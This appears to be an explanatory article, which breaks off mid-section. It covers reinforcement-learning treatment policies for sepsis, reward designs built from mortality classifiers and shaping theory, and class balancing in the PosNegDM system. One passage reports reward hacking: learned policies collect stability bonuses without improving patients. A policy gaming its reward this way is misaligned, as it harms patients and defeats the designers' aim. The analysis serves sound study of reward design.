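# Using a frozen mortality classifier as a reward signal to train a sepsis treatment policy in intensive care

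## What are sepsis care, treatment policies and offline learning?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to an infection. Hospitals treat it with antibiotics and, when blood pressure falls, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. How much fluid and vasopressor a patient should get, and when, remains unsettled. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked for an answer by applying reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that searches for the decisions with the best long-run result, to hospital records. This produces a treatment policy, a rule that maps a patient's condition to a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. In some of this work, a second model, a mortality classifier, predicts whether the patient will die, and the treatment policy is trained on its predictions. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis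 Treatment* (Tamboli, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, PosNegDM.

### Sepsis and its two treatments

There are about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths from it each year, according to the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians grade the organ failure with the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24. By the criteria in *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department*, a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis if their score rises by two points or more. Septic shock is the severe form, in which a patient who has had enough fluid still needs a vasopressor to keep average arterial pressure at 65 mmHg and has a blood lactate level that stays above 2 mmol per litre. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen.

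In sepsis the blood vessels widen, so the blood no longer fills them properly and the organs get too little flow. Fluids refill the vessels and let the heart pump more with each beat, but too much fluid dilutes the clotting factors and leaks into the lungs and other organs. Vasopressors narrow the vessels and make the heart contract harder. They can damage tissue where the flow becomes too weak, strain the heart and disturb its rhythm. Since either treatment can raise blood pressure, a clinician can often use more of one and less of the other, and there is disagreement about the right balance.

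Clinicians treating sepsis can give a lot of fluid first and keep vasopressors in reserve (a liberal strategy), or start vasopressors early and limit fluid (a restrictive strategy). In the CLOVERS trial, reported in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023), Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues assigned 1,563 patients at 60 US centres to one of these strategies for 24 hours. The restrictive group got about 2.1 litres less fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the restrictive group had died before going home, against 14.9% of the liberal group (95% confidence interval for the difference: 4.4 points fewer to 2.6 points more). In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,000 patients with septic shock at 51 sites in three countries. In both groups, the median patient spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90,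 16.4% of patients had died with early vasopressors and 14.4% with more fluid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fluid on the lungs was reported less often with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%), but staff knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have reported it more readily in the fluids group.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) also leave room for clinical judgment. They suggest giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. For patients who still have poor circulation after that, they suggest "either a liberal or a restrictive fluid resuscitation strategy", depending on the patient and the hospital. The society rates the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as low.

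These trials compared average outcomes, and their results make it unlikely that moving every patient from one strategy to the other would save a large share of lives, at least in the first day of care. Some patients may still do better with more fluid and others with less. The trials' subgroup analyses found no clear sign of this, but subgroups are small, so the analyses could have missed real differences. A treatment policy that adjusts the dose to each patient assumes that such differences exist and that hospital records contain enough information to find them.

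### From hospital records to 25 actions

The usual source of records is MIMIC-III, which covers more than forty thousand patients who stayed in the critical care units of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). A successor, PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV*, covers over 65,000 intensive care patients from the same hospital, and version 3.1 spans 2008 to 2022, according to Brown University's *MIMIC-IV* guide. PosNegDM uses the older database, so the dosing habits it records predate both trials.

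Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, prepared patient data in what has become the standard way. They selected 17,898 patients who met the criteria for sepsis, of whom 2,315 died. For each patient, they took data from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it and divided them into at most 18 four-hour windows. They averaged or summed repeated readings of the same quantity within a window. Each window became a list of 48 numbers: vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory values such as lactate and creatinine, urine and other fluid output, age, organ failure scores, and whether the patient was on a ventilator. Most studies use a similar list, though some lists are shorter.

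In septic shock, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour window. Studies still use four-hour windows largely because earlier studies did. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) list thirteen earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour windows. They compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, and the policies with the best and most stable results overall came from one-hour and two-hour windows, under one of the two training methods they tried.

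Treatments are simplified in a similar way. Raghu and colleagues recorded the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window, and sorted each into five levels. Level 0 means none, and the other four levels are quartiles of the doses that patients received. Sun and Tang instead use fixed limits, which are equivalent to the following values for a four-hour window.

| Level | Fluid in four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
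|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

Five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels form a grid of 25 possible actions. The grid doesn't record the type of fluid, the choice of drug, or how the dose changed within the window, so ten minutes at a high vasopressor rate falls into the same cell as four hours at that rate.

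### One patient, three windows

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman has pneumonia and her blood pressure has dropped. Her record covers three time windows, after which she leaves intensive care alive.

| Window | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Treatment | Action (fluid, vasopressor) | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 4.1 | 1,200 mL, no vasopressor | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.98 |
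| 2 | 61 | 3.4 | 600 mL, vasopressor up to 0.10 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 68 | 2.1 | 200 mL, vasopressor up to 0.06 | (1, 1) | +1 | 1 |

Her *state* in a window is all 48 numbers, of which the table shows two. The *action* is the pair of dose levels. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of her states and actions, together with her survival. The *reward* is the number that training maximizes. In this example, as in Tamboli and colleagues' PosNegDM, it is zero until the last window, then +1 for survival or −1 for death. Other designs add smaller rewards before the last window.

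The *return* from a given window is the sum of the rewards from that window onwards, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every window of delay. With γ = 0.99, the return from her first window is 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 1, or about 0.98. With γ = 1, the return equals the final reward, 1 for survival or −1 for death. If a share p of patients survive under a policy, its average return is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the policy with the highest average return also has the highest survival rate.

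A *policy* assigns each state either a single action or a probability for each of the 25 actions. The clinicians who treated this woman also had a policy, though an unwritten one, which researchers call the *behaviour policy*. A learned policy might choose (1, 2) in her first window, which means less fluid and an earlier vasopressor. We cannot tell from her record how she would have fared under that treatment, because it contains only the treatment she got.

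### Learning without trying

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. A program takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and adjusts its policy. Sometimes it takes a random action to see what happens. This is harmless in a video game, but in intensive care a random action could mean giving two litres of fluid to a patient whose lungs are already filling, or withholding a vasopressor from one whose blood pressure is collapsing. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) calls it infeasible or even unethical to evaluate a policy on patients in this way.

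Clinical trials assign treatment at random, but only between strategies that clinicians already consider defensible. In CLOVERS, the clinical team could also override the protocol at any time. Free exploration would have to cover a much wider range of treatments. Just three windows allow 25³ = 15,625 different treatment sequences, almost as many as there are patients in the cohort of Raghu and colleagues. Researchers cannot explore on a computer instead because, as Tamboli and colleagues point out, no simulator exists that can supply a patient's next state after an arbitrary treatment.

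*Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy only from past records, without exploration. It works best for treatments with good *support*, meaning that clinicians gave them to similar patients often enough for the records to be informative. For other treatments, a model has to extrapolate, and the records contain nothing to correct its errors. Riachi and colleagues describe a known tendency of such methods to overestimate the return of actions absent from the data.

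The simplest way to get a policy from records is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to copy clinicians by predicting their actions from the state. With 25 separate actions, the usual penalty is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clinician's choice. If a model gives a probability of 60% to the action (3, 0) in the invented patient's first window, the penalty is about 0.51. At 10% it is 2.30. The penalty doesn't depend on outcomes, so the clone learns the clinicians' mistakes along with their good decisions. Tamboli and colleagues, who compare PosNegDM with a cloned policy, trained the clone on survivors only. Cloning can also be used to estimate the behaviour policy itself. Sun and Tang do this because both their training method and their evaluation need to know how likely clinicians were to choose each action.

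The *Decision Transformer*, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Decision Transformer* (2021), imitates recorded actions while taking the outcome into account. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT and other language models, and processes a trajectory as a sequence, like the words in a sentence. Each state comes after the *return-to-go*, the undiscounted sum of the rewards still to come. The invented patient becomes the sequence (+1, s₁, a₁, +1, s₂, a₂, +1, s₃, a₃), where s and a are her states and actions. A patient who died would have −1 in the same places. During training the network learns to predict each action from the items before it. An operator then gives the trained network a desired return, such as +1, and the patient's current state, and the network produces an action that fits both. After each step the operator subtracts any reward received from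 the desired return. On nine simulated locomotion tasks, with 100 as the score of an expert, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and behaviour cloning 46.4. Cloning only the best-scoring part of the data closed much of that gap, so much of the method's advantage may come from selecting good examples to imitate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return-to-go matters for the next action. With a single reward at the end, as in the sepsis example, the earlier ones are identical to it. Entering +1 is then close to asking what clinicians did for similar patients who lived, and those patients may have lived for reasons other than the treatment.

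### How to judge a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. A mortality classifier takes a patient's state and outputs a probability of death or, equivalently, of survival. A threshold, often 50%, converts that probability into a prediction that the patient will die or survive.

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. When one outcome is rare, it can make a classifier look better than it is. The test set for PosNegDM contains 5,321 trajectories from patients who survived and 563 from patients who died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have an accuracy of 90.4%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients who died that the classifier flagged, which would be zero for this model.

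Tamboli and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.7% for their mortality classifier. If they calculated this from one prediction per trajectory, the classifier made about 194 errors. Its sensitivity could then be anywhere from about 66%, if every error was a missed death, to 100%, if every error was a false alarm.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk of death die, and likewise at every other level of risk. Two classifiers can classify every patient the same way, and so have the same accuracy and sensitivity, while one gives a dying patient a 55% risk and the other gives 99%. This difference matters when a treatment policy learns from the predicted probability rather than the classification. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A model that gave every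 patient in the PosNegDM test set a 9.6% risk of death would be well calibrated, because 9.6% of them died, but it would not distinguish between patients.

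## Why reward a treatment policy with predicted survival?

In the standard sepsis records, up to 18 treatment decisions are followed by a single outcome. When a patient dies, the record doesn't show which decisions, if any, contributed to the death. Predicted survival can help because a model can update it in every time window, providing a reward each time. Some published designs use these predictions to help the policy learn to improve actual survival, while others make predicted survival the goal itself.

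### One outcome after many decisions

The simplest design rewards only the final outcome, as PosNegDM does. Komorowski and colleagues used +100 for survival and −100 for death in 2018, according to Riachi and colleagues, and other groups have used 15 or 1. When this is the only reward, its size doesn't affect which policy is best, because multiplying every return by 100 leaves their order unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, timing has little effect. At the first window, a death 17 windows later still counts 84% as much as an immediate one.

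Riachi and colleagues consider this reward simpler and harder to get wrong than one built from severity scores, but it gives a learner little information. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) divided the stays of 18,472 sepsis patients into hours. Only 1,828 of the patients died, so deaths made up 0.07% of the hourly states. After training with rewards of +1 and −1, the model of expected return still gave patients in their last 24 hours before death a median value above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

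Survival is also a noisy measure of treatment quality. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite the best care (Xu, Habib and colleagues, *MEDR*, 2026). This noise averages out over thousands of patients, but dividing them among 25 possible actions in every window leaves fewer patients to average over for each action.

As a remedy, Nanayakkara trained a network to estimate the chance of dying within the next hour, and used the chance of surviving that hour in place of the discount factor. The resulting values separated survivors from non-survivors much better. Part of that improvement follows from the network's training examples, which included many states from just before a death.

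### Rewards from severity scores

Clinicians judge a patient's progress long before the outcome, from signs such as lactate and organ function. In 2017 Raghu's group turned this into a reward, which is still in use. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives it with the following constants, alongside +15 for survival and −15 for death:

reward = −0.025 (if SOFA stays the same and above zero) − 0.125 × (rise in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(rise in lactate)

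Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the lactate term can never exceed 2 in one window. In the invented example of the 67-year-old woman, lactate falls from 4.1 to 3.4 between the first two windows, which adds 1.21 to the reward. A one-point fall in her SOFA score would add 0.125. Lactate can therefore easily dominate the formula, even though it looks like a measure of organ failure with lactate added.

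The cap also creates a loophole. If lactate rises by 4 mmol per litre in one window, the penalty is 2.0. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four windows, the rewards total 6.1. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the policy has gained 4.1. That is small compared with the gap of 30 between the rewards for survival and death, but a policy could in principle gain it more than once.

The policies trained on such rewards had a more visible problem. One policy from Raghu's group recommended lower doses of both treatments for severely ill patients. According to Gottesman and colleagues, as reported by Riachi and colleagues, this happens because clinicians treat severe sepsis aggressively and the reward penalises these patients' high SOFA scores, so the data pair aggressive treatment with low rewards. The records contain almost no severely ill patients who went untreated, so there is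 little data from which to learn that withholding treatment is worse.

Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018) kept a similar reward in their follow-up, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, but started from a clone of the clinicians' policy and changed it in small steps. Their best-scoring combination used the learned policy for patients of medium severity and the clinicians' policy for the rest.

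Severity scores such as SOFA remain popular as rewards. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from SOFA because clinicians can interpret the score easily and it suits step-by-step evaluation better than the final outcome does. But someone has to choose the weights in such a reward by hand. A mortality classifier instead learns from patient records which measurements are associated with death, and how strongly.

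### A reward made of predicted risk

In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) built an early reward of this kind. They used the records of 15,415 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,880 died, to train a small neural network to predict death from the measurements in a single window. Its test accuracy was 73.1%, which is hard to judge because they do not report the share of deaths in the test set. Predicting survival for everyone would be 88% accurate on the whole cohort, but 50% accurate if half the test cases were deaths.

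The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death from one window to the next. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If f(o) is the predicted probability of death from the current measurements o, and o′ stands for the next measurements, then

reward = log[f(o)/(1 − f(o))] − log[f(o′)/(1 − f(o′))]

If the predicted risk of death falls from 30% to 10%, the log-odds fall from −0.85 to −2.20, and the reward is 1.35. If the risk then rises back to 30%, the reward is −1.35.

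The formula printed in the paper multiplies the second logarithm by an extra factor, f(o′). Read literally, the formula would turn the reward of 1.35 for a patient's improvement into a penalty of 0.63. The surrounding text describes a plain change in log-odds, so the factor is almost certainly a misprint. Riachi and colleagues reproduce the extra factor in their survey.

Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. Log-odds also help correct for how they trained the predictor, on batches with equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, which inflates the predicted risks. On the log-odds scale, this adds roughly the same constant to every prediction, so subtracting one prediction from another removes it.

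Rewarding a fall in the log-odds of death also has a drawback. A fall in risk from 60% to 40% gives a reward of 0.81, and a fall from 2% to 1% gives 0.70. If the predictions are right, the first prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients and the second prevents one, yet the rewards are nearly equal. So even with a perfect predictor, the policy with the highest average reward may not be the one with the fewest deaths.

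Without discounting, the return is the predicted log-odds of death in the first window minus the log-odds in the last, because the predictions in between cancel when the rewards are added up. The return doesn't include the real outcome, so two patients with the same first prediction and a last prediction of 10% get the same return even if one died and the other lived.

Peng and colleagues compared three policies with the physicians' own. A kernel policy looks up the 300 most similar patient histories and copies the treatments of those who survived. A deep-learning policy estimates the return of each action and tends to choose the action with the highest estimate. A mixture policy combines the two, with weights that depend on the patient's age, organ function and other features. They estimated each policy's value from the physicians' records with a doubly robust method, which combines reweighted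 records with a model of expected return.

| Policy | Estimated value | Same action as physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 3.76 | – |
| Kernel | 4.46 | 30.5% |
| Deep learning | 4.23 | 15.1% |
| Mixture | 5.03 or 5.72 | 29.6% |

The two values for the mixture come from two versions of the model of expected return. They differ by 0.69, which is more than the deep-learning policy's lead over the physicians, though Peng and colleagues describe their results as insensitive to the choice of version. When they resampled the test patients, the mixture sometimes scored lower than the other policies.

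The headline comparison is 5.72 against 3.76. Since both policies start from the same patients, the gap of 1.96 means that the later log-odds of death are lower by 1.96 on average, and the odds about seven times lower. That would cut this cohort's death rate from 12% to about 2%. The large trials of fluid and vasopressor strategies found differences of one or two percentage points, in either direction. A sevenfold effect from adjusting the same two treatments is very hard to believe, and an error in the predictor or in the estimation method seems more likely to explain most of it.

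The policies' treatment choices give another reason for doubt. The deep-learning policy chose the maximum dose of both drugs 3.8 times as often as physicians did, even though the researchers had barred actions that physicians rarely took with similar patients. The kernel policy withheld both treatments about twice as often as physicians did and hardly ever recommended vasopressors. The two policies chose the same action only 18.2% of the time, yet both scored higher than the physicians. Physicians may have been giving too much to some patients and too little to others, but the measure may also be too crude to distinguish good treatment from bad.

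Peng and colleagues write that they chose the accumulation of low mortality risk as their objective because they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality itself. They also call for careful clinical judgment to guard against the high-dose recommendations.

In *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) penalised their policy in every window by the log-odds of death in hospital, whereas Peng and colleagues used the change in log-odds. The policy uses a patient simulator to plan five windows, or 20 hours, ahead. It chooses whether to sedate and ventilate the patient, as well as how much fluid and vasopressor to give. The researchers fitted the penalty function on a separate part of the data.

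A penalty of this kind accumulates from window to window instead of cancelling out. The log-odds are negative when the predicted risk is below 50%, so each further window below that level lowers the total. This does little harm with a fixed horizon of five windows, but over whole stays it would favour long ones. Parbhoo and colleagues conclude that their policy "significantly reduces the risk of mortality" for 3,000 held-out patients, but they estimated the accumulated log-odds, and they acknowledge that such a reward is often a surrogate for the real aim.

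### Adding a prediction to the real outcome

A designer can also keep the real outcome and add the predictions to it. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) did this with 21,189 intensive care stays in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. Their policy receives a reward of +1 when a patient leaves hospital and −1 when a patient dies. On every other step, the reward is the drop in a mortality index, which is the probability of death predicted by a model made of many small decision trees. The index predicted death better than SOFA did. In 85% of random pairs of one patient who died and one survivor, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died. But at the threshold the researchers examined, only about a third of the patients it flagged died.

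Adding the index lowered the policy's average recommended fluid dose from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. It also lowered the share of clinicians' actions that the method rejected as clearly worse than its own choice, from 69.9% to 64.0%. Liu and colleagues take the closer agreement as a sign that the index reflects clinicians' short-term goals. They may be right, but a reward meant only to speed up learning should not change which policy is best.

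Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which additions have this property. Their theorem concerns *potential-based shaping*, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it with later qualifications. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a step from state s to state s′, add to the existing reward the amount

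F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Over a record that runs from s₀ to a final state s_T, the additions sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each potential in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero in every final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the patient's condition at the start and on nothing that the policy does, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and keep their order.

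The potential at the end must be zero for both survivors and non-survivors. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. The theorem's converse is that, apart from rescaling the whole reward or shifting it by a constant, no other addition of this type is safe without knowing more about how patients respond to treatment and how the outcome reward works.

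Riachi and colleagues suggest using predicted mortality as a potential function Φ. Since the theorem holds for any Φ, even a poor classifier would leave the best policy unchanged. But the theorem covers the ideal solution, and a learner with limited records may arrive at a different policy. The classifier could therefore make the best policy easier or harder to find, and a good one should bring the learner closer to it.

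Peng and colleagues' reward resembles F, with the negative log-odds as the potential. But they don't add it to an outcome reward, and the last potential is not zero. If it had been zero, every policy would have had almost the same return, leaving almost nothing to learn. So nearly all of what their policy learned came from the last potential, which should be zero according to the theorem.

Two invented patients illustrate the difference. Both start with a predicted risk of 30%. One dies although the predicted risk has fallen to 2%. The other survives with a last predicted risk of 10%. The table gives the total undiscounted reward.

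| Reward | Risk falls to 2%, patient dies | Risk falls to 10%, patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone (+1 or −1) | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fall in log-odds alone (Peng and colleagues) | 3.04 | 1.35 |
| Outcome plus fall in risk, except on the last step (Liu and colleagues) | −0.72 | 1.20 |
| Outcome plus potential-based shaping | −0.70 | 1.30 |

If the reward is only the fall in log-odds, the patient who died gets the higher reward. With potential-based shaping that uses the negative of the predicted risk as the potential, the patients' rewards differ by exactly 2, the same as when the reward is the outcome alone.

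Liu and colleagues' reward comes close to this, but it never adds back the predicted risk in the last window. Averaged over patients, their return is the outcome reward, plus the predicted risk at the start, minus the predicted risk at the end. Although the real outcome has most of the weight, a policy that caused one more death per 100 patients would still score higher if it lowered the average final prediction by more than two percentage points. This may explain part of the change in recommended doses. Another part may arise because Liu and colleagues sort patients into 200 groups and treat each group as one state. Predicted risk varies within a group, so it is not strictly a function of the state.

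### Risk under the clinicians' care

Riachi and colleagues raise another objection to rewards like that of Peng and colleagues. A predictor trained on hospital records estimates a patient's chance of death if clinicians continue their usual treatment, and that chance may be different under another policy. For example, a condition might be dangerous without vasopressors, but if clinicians always treat it promptly, most patients in the records survive and the predictor rates it as low risk. A policy that brings patients into this condition and then withholds vasopressors would collect the reward when they enter it, and the records would contain no examples of what happens next.

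If a policy controls treatment for 72 hours and clinicians then take over, the right quantity to measure at the end of the 72 hours is the risk of death under the clinicians' care. The final prediction can then be a reasonable stand-in for an outcome that lies beyond the record. This requires the reward to use the probability itself rather than its logarithm, and to count deaths within the 72 hours as deaths. It also requires the predictor to be accurate for patients treated under the new policy, whose combinations of measurements and treatments may be rare in the records. Peng and colleagues' design meets neither of the first two requirements, and nobody can check the third from the records alone.

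The objection is much weaker with potential-based shaping, because a potential that reflects the clinicians' habits may guide the learner poorly but cannot change which policy is best.

### Two alternatives from 2026

Recent work has moved away from using predicted mortality as the reward, but has not returned to using the outcome alone. Xu and colleagues' system, medR, uses a large language model to write the reward function. The model picks the measurements that matter for the disease and writes a potential that is higher when those measurements are closer to normal. The potential gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as time passes. The reward in each hour is the change in this potential minus a penalty for the dose. Mortality is not a term in the reward, but Xu and colleagues use it to design the reward function. They give the language model each measurement's correlation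 with death before it picks the measurements. Later they compare candidate reward functions, partly by how strongly total reward is associated with survival and a stable SOFA score in the records.

They argue that the usual mix of outcome and severity rewards invites *reward hacking*, in which a policy collects reward without achieving what the designers wanted. They report that policies trained on such mixes collect bonuses for stability by keeping patients in a safe condition that does not improve. The evidence is indirect. On recorded trajectories, total mixed reward correlated poorly with a measure of improvement per dose, and policies trained on mixed rewards had low estimated values in two other tasks, ventilation and dialysis.

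For sepsis, the better version of medR had an estimated value of −12.37, compared with −13.12 for a reward based on SOFA alone, −17.73 for a mixed reward and −45.34 for a reward based on the outcome alone. The confidence intervals for medR and the SOFA reward overlap. Xu and colleagues calculated these values with a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so even the policy trained only on survival was not evaluated by survival.

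The sum behind the shaping theorem also applies to medR. With no outcome reward underneath, the changes in potential add up to the discounted final potential minus the starting one. So if two patients reach the same final condition at the same hour, the one who stabilised early receives no more reward from the potential than the one who stabilised late. Xu and colleagues, however, expect the shrinking potential to push the policy towards early stabilisation. The shrinking instead favours short records and makes the dose penalty weigh more heavily in long ones.

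Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, learn the reward from discharge summaries using a method called CN-PR. A language model scores the course of each patient's illness from 1 (a rapid death) to 5 (survival with good recovery). Another network then learns a reward for each state and action so that stays with higher scores have higher total rewards. On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Unlike the outcome reward or a mortality classifier, the scores can distinguish a survivor who goes home well from one who leaves dependent on dialysis.

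Tan and colleagues used the same learning method to train policies on this reward and on three older ones. They then looked at whether patients did worse when their clinicians departed further from a policy's recommendations. For deaths, the link was about as strong for CN-PR as for the outcome reward. For days without organ support and time to recovery from shock, it was stronger for CN-PR. Tan and colleagues did not compare the policies' estimated values, because each would be in the units of its own reward. For the same reason, Peng and colleagues' 5.72 cannot be compared with a figure from a study that used another reward.

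Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations, and it is hard to rule out that severity of illness explains them. Clinicians give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so a policy that tends to recommend low doses will differ most from the clinicians in the patients who were likely to do badly, even if the doses make no difference. Tan and colleagues adjust for severity at the start of the record but not for how patients changed afterwards. They also test a policy that picks doses at random and find only weak links with outcomes, but a policy that always recommends low doses would have been a harder test.

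## How does a frozen classifier train a treatment model?

The rewards described so far assign a number to each step of a recorded stay, and a learning algorithm then finds which treatments tend to come before high numbers. In PosNegDM, the treatment model instead forecasts the patient's next state, a mortality classifier scores the forecast for predicted survival, and training adjusts the treatment model to raise that score. Tamboli and colleagues first train the classifier, then freeze it and use its scores to train the treatment model.

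### Training the classifier

The classifier is a small neural network with five fully connected layers of 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The network's input is the patient's state in a single four-hour window, with no information about earlier windows. If that state is the usual list of 48 numbers, the network has about 20,000 adjustable weights, or *parameters*.

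Training starts from random parameters. In each step, the network predicts outcomes for a batch of recorded states. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, here the cross-entropy for the patient's true outcome. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased. The training program uses it to move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch.

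The training set contains 12,411 patients who survived and 1,319 who died, so a network can reach a fairly low loss by predicting survival for nearly everyone. Tamboli and colleagues therefore added artificial deaths with a method called Borderline SMOTE. The original SMOTE creates a new case on the line between two real ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, give the rule. It takes a case x_i from the rarer class, picks one of the five most similar cases in that class, x_j, at random, and computes

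x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one patient who died had a lactate of 4.0 and a mean pressure of 54, and a similar one had 6.0 and 62. With λ = 0.25, the artificial patient has a lactate of 4.5 and a pressure of 56, and also counts as a death.

*Borderline-SMOTE* (Han, Wang and Mao, 2005) introduced the version that concentrates on difficult cases. It generates synthetic deaths only from borderline ones, where at least half, but not all, of the most similar patients survived. A second variant, also described in *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), can interpolate towards a survivor as well, but never more than halfway. Tamboli and colleagues do not say which variant they used.

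Interpolation suits blood pressure better than it suits yes-or-no measurements. An artificial death interpolated between a patient on a ventilator and one who is not could have a ventilator value of 0.25. The *BorderlineSMOTE* page of the software library imbalanced-learn points to another method, SMOTENC, for data that mix continuous and categorical values. Tamboli and colleagues avoided a more serious mistake by resampling only the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications resample all the data before splitting off a test set, which lets information about test patients into training.

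### What balancing does to the predicted risk

Copying deaths until they equal survivors in number also inflates the classifier's probabilities of death. The odds of death for a patient in a given state are the ratio of deaths to survivors in the data, multiplied by how many times as common that state is among patients who died as among survivors. Copying changes the first factor from 1,319/12,411 to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. All the odds therefore become 9.4 times larger, which adds ln 9.4, or about 2.24, to the log-odds of death.

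For a true risk of 10%, the odds rise from 0.11 to 1.05, and the predicted risk is 51%. Other risks change as follows.

| True risk of death | Predicted risk after full balancing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% |

With a threshold of 50%, such a classifier would predict death for every patient whose true risk is above average.

Tamboli and colleagues do not state how many synthetic deaths they added. Full balancing is the default in common software, but the calculation is exact only if the added deaths are plain copies and the model fits the balanced data well. Borderline SMOTE adds synthetic deaths among patients who resemble survivors, so it probably inflates those patients' predicted risks most.

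On real data, the distortion can vary with the balancing method. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict ovarian cancer, with training data in which 19% of cases were malignant. The calculated shift from balancing the classes is 1.44 in the log-odds. They measured shifts of 1.32 with SMOTE and up to 1.50 with other balancing methods, while the model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed.

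*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets. Among Norwegian hospital admissions for sepsis and related conditions, 7.4% of which ended in death, the calculated shift is 2.53 and the measured shift was 2.53 or 2.54 with every method. For deaths within 48 hours in a German intensive care unit, the calculated shift is 3.03, but SMOTE produced only 0.36. Both models were of the same type, but the Norwegian one used only age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes, while the German one used vital signs, laboratory values and treatments. With many measurements, a flexible model can probably separate the artificial deaths from the survivors around them without raising every patient's predicted risk. PosNegDM's classifier also uses many measurements, so the estimate of 2.24 may be too high. However, SMOTE shifted a neural network with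 35 inputs in the same study by 1.47, compared with a calculated 1.82.

A constant shift is easy to correct. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did so by refitting only the model's intercept on the original data. Tamboli and colleagues report no such step. The shift cancels out in the reward that Peng's group used, but PosNegDM uses the classifier's score directly in its loss.

### Why the classifier is frozen

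After the first stage, Tamboli and colleagues fix the classifier's parameters and rename it the *feedback reinforcer*. They run it in inference mode, where it makes predictions without learning, so that it does not interfere with the treatment model's training. Inference mode normally also turns off dropout, which disables a random share of the units (here 20%) during training to discourage memorisation. With dropout off, the same state always gets the same score.

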